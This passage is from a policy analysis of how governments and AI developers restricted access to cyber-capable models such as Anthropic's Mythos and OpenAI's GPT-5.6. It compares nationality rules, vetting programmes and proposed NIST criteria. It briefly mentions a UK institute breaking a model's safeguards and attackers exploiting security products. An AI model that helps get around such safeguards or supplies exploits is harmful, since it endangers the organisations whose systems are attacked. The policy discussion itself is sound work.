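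The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still addresses the concern behind the June order. The company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This is a better way to address the risk of compulsion, because it treats a British hospital differently from a contractor for the Chinese army, although both are foreign.

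The weakness is that a company decides who may use the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that when regulation shifts from controlling technology to controlling its use, firms become the gatekeepers, and their commercial incentives may not match the public's interests. Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government only in the top tier.

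### The first release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The White House's cyber and science offices had asked for the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over which companies could use GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. The White House withheld messages about partners from Protect Democracy. Those messages begin on 25 June, which fits the Axios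 account better.

Neither side published criteria, so it is hard to tell how the choice of companies related to risk. The limit applied to all three versions of the model, including Terra, which OpenAI describes as competitive in performance with GPT-5.5, a model already on the market. Unless Terra is much better at hacking than at other work, limiting only Sol, the strongest version, would have addressed most of the concern.

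Limiting access to a short list of companies reduces the number of people who can misuse a model while officials finish testing it. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The exact choice of companies matters little for that purpose if the restriction is brief, as it was here. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to the Center for American Progress.

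OpenAI nevertheless objected that the process kept its best tools from defenders and from partners abroad, and should not become the default. It had a good point about defenders, because its own programme was already vetting thousands of them and officials could have let those it had approved join the preview.

### Allied governments and foreign companies

Ten days before the June order, Anthropic offered Mythos to 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new organisations were based in 15 countries. But the list of 26 June contained only US institutions. In October, Anthropic was still working with the government to make more organisations eligible for its top tier, in the United States and abroad.

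Allied governments have a separate claim to access, because some of them test models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work, to the UK's AI Security Institute as well as to CAISI. Conner noted that it is unclear whether the US framework still permits this. The executive order does not mention foreign governments, but an ally that counted as a trusted partner would have to wait at least until the US government's 30-day review ended. Any outright ban would have to come from the unpublished framework or from officials' influence over the choice of partners.

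The best reason to restrict even allies is that each government with unguarded access is another place the model's abilities could leak from, and allied intelligence services have hacking operations of their own. But the same software runs in London and Chicago, so when a British team finds and reports a flaw, that protects Americans too. American officials would also lose a good source of warnings if they shut out the UK institute, which made progress against Fable 5's safeguards.

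Excluding foreign companies also has a strategic drawback. Brookings argues that the June order badly damaged the administration's own plan to spread American AI around the world. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that some countries will rely more on models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese. American officials would then have no say over who uses those models.

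### Criteria that an applicant could read

The purpose of choosing trusted partners, under the executive order, is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no test for who qualifies and, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, does not define the term. In the paper that proposed research centres as assessors, Liu also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. These would be what the Federation of American Scientists calls "function-based criteria", under which an organisation qualifies by the work it does.

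NIST is a sensible choice because it already writes public security standards that companies use, although it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Anthropic's programme shows that the criteria for access to a Mythos-class model can be public. Publishing the criteria helps impostors prepare, but a listing in an independent registry is hard to fake even if everyone knows it is required.

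An organisation's function shows that it needs a model, but not that it can be trusted with one. The South Korean telecommunications company would probably have passed a test based on function alone. NIST would therefore also have to set minimum security controls and specify when foreign control of an applicant matters. RUSI recommends applying established information security principles, such as giving each user only the access the job requires and limiting how long that access lasts.

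Whether an applicant gets access can depend on which rule is chosen. Suppose a rural hospital in Nebraska has no security staff and hires a 30-person firm to protect it. The firm is incorporated in the United States but owned by a British company, and two of its engineers are Indian citizens on work visas. The firm wants to use a Mythos-class model to confirm and repair weaknesses in the hospital's systems.

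| Rule | Could the firm use the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality (12 June) | Only in part | Export rules normally treat a company incorporated in the United States as American, but the two engineers would need a licence |
| US critical infrastructure (26 June) | Only if the firm itself was on the list | The exemption covered listed organisations and their employees, not their contractors |
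| Anthropic's vetting | Probably | The firm can apply for itself, then for permission to serve clients |
| Selection with the government (GPT-5.6) | Almost certainly not | About 20 companies took part, and there was no public way to apply |
| Published function-based criteria | It depends on the wording | A test for those who operate infrastructure would exclude the firm, and a test for those who defend it would not |

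The nationality rule gives the strangest result, because it excludes two engineers who may know the hospital's network best but takes no account of the British owner, which could direct the whole firm. The rule would have excluded the firm entirely if the owner had incorporated it in London.

Anthropic would examine the work more closely. The firm would have to run the model itself, have its staff review the output, and give the hospital only finished reports or repairs. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and on applications to serve clients in about a week, so the firm could start work within two weeks. British ownership would probably not prevent approval, but approval might be refused if the owner's government could force it to hand over a list of the hospital's weaknesses.

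NIST would need to write criteria that admit the people who do a hospital's security work. Criteria written for operators would exclude them and admit a hospital that has nobody to use the model.

Developers can avoid some of these judgments by restricting what users receive. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security products would run the model in the background and give customers only a specific result, such as an alert or a suggested patch. A hospital could benefit without anyone there being able to ask for an exploit. This would suit many small organisations better than a trusted-partner scheme. However, an attacker could upload widely used open-source code, claim to be defending it, and exploit the flaws the product lists. Somebody also still has to decide which companies may build the products.

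### Early access as a commercial advantage

Early access can be worth a lot of money. A 12-day preview matters little to most businesses, but Anthropic gave its first partners a Mythos-class model in April and did not open one to general applications until October. For those six months, a security company with the model could offer its customers something that an equally good rival without it could not.

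Developers can also favour their own products. Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August, when chosen partners were still building the model into their products and other companies could only register interest. Anthropic may have started with its own product because it was the easiest to control, but it was also deciding when its competitors could use the model.

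When officials choose who gets access, they can do so for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that vague rules give the executive "a great deal of discretion", which it could use against particular companies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that officials chose any partner for political reasons, but outsiders could not tell if they had, because they have no list of partners or criteria for choosing them.

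Defenders of early access can answer that some advantage is unavoidable, since a staged release is meant to give the people who repair software a head start. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also cautions in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that the government may ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration in return for early access. Such conditions would offset some of the partners' advantage, but they would also give officials more influence over those companies.

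One reason to keep partners' names secret is that attackers could try to steal their accounts. This cannot apply to every partner, since OpenAI has publicly named several of its own, including US Bank and Zscaler. Where names must stay secret, officials could still publish how many organisations applied and the number, size and industry of those they approved.

The objection is much stronger against private lists than against head starts. A company that Anthropic turns down can compare itself with published requirements and apply again after seven days, although Anthropic will also judge the second application. A company missing from the GPT-5.6 list could not find out why. For restrictions that last months, NIST's criteria should come with written reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone who does not compete with the applicant. An appeal would probably take longer than a 12-day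 preview, so for short previews a firm limit on how long a private list can last would be more useful.
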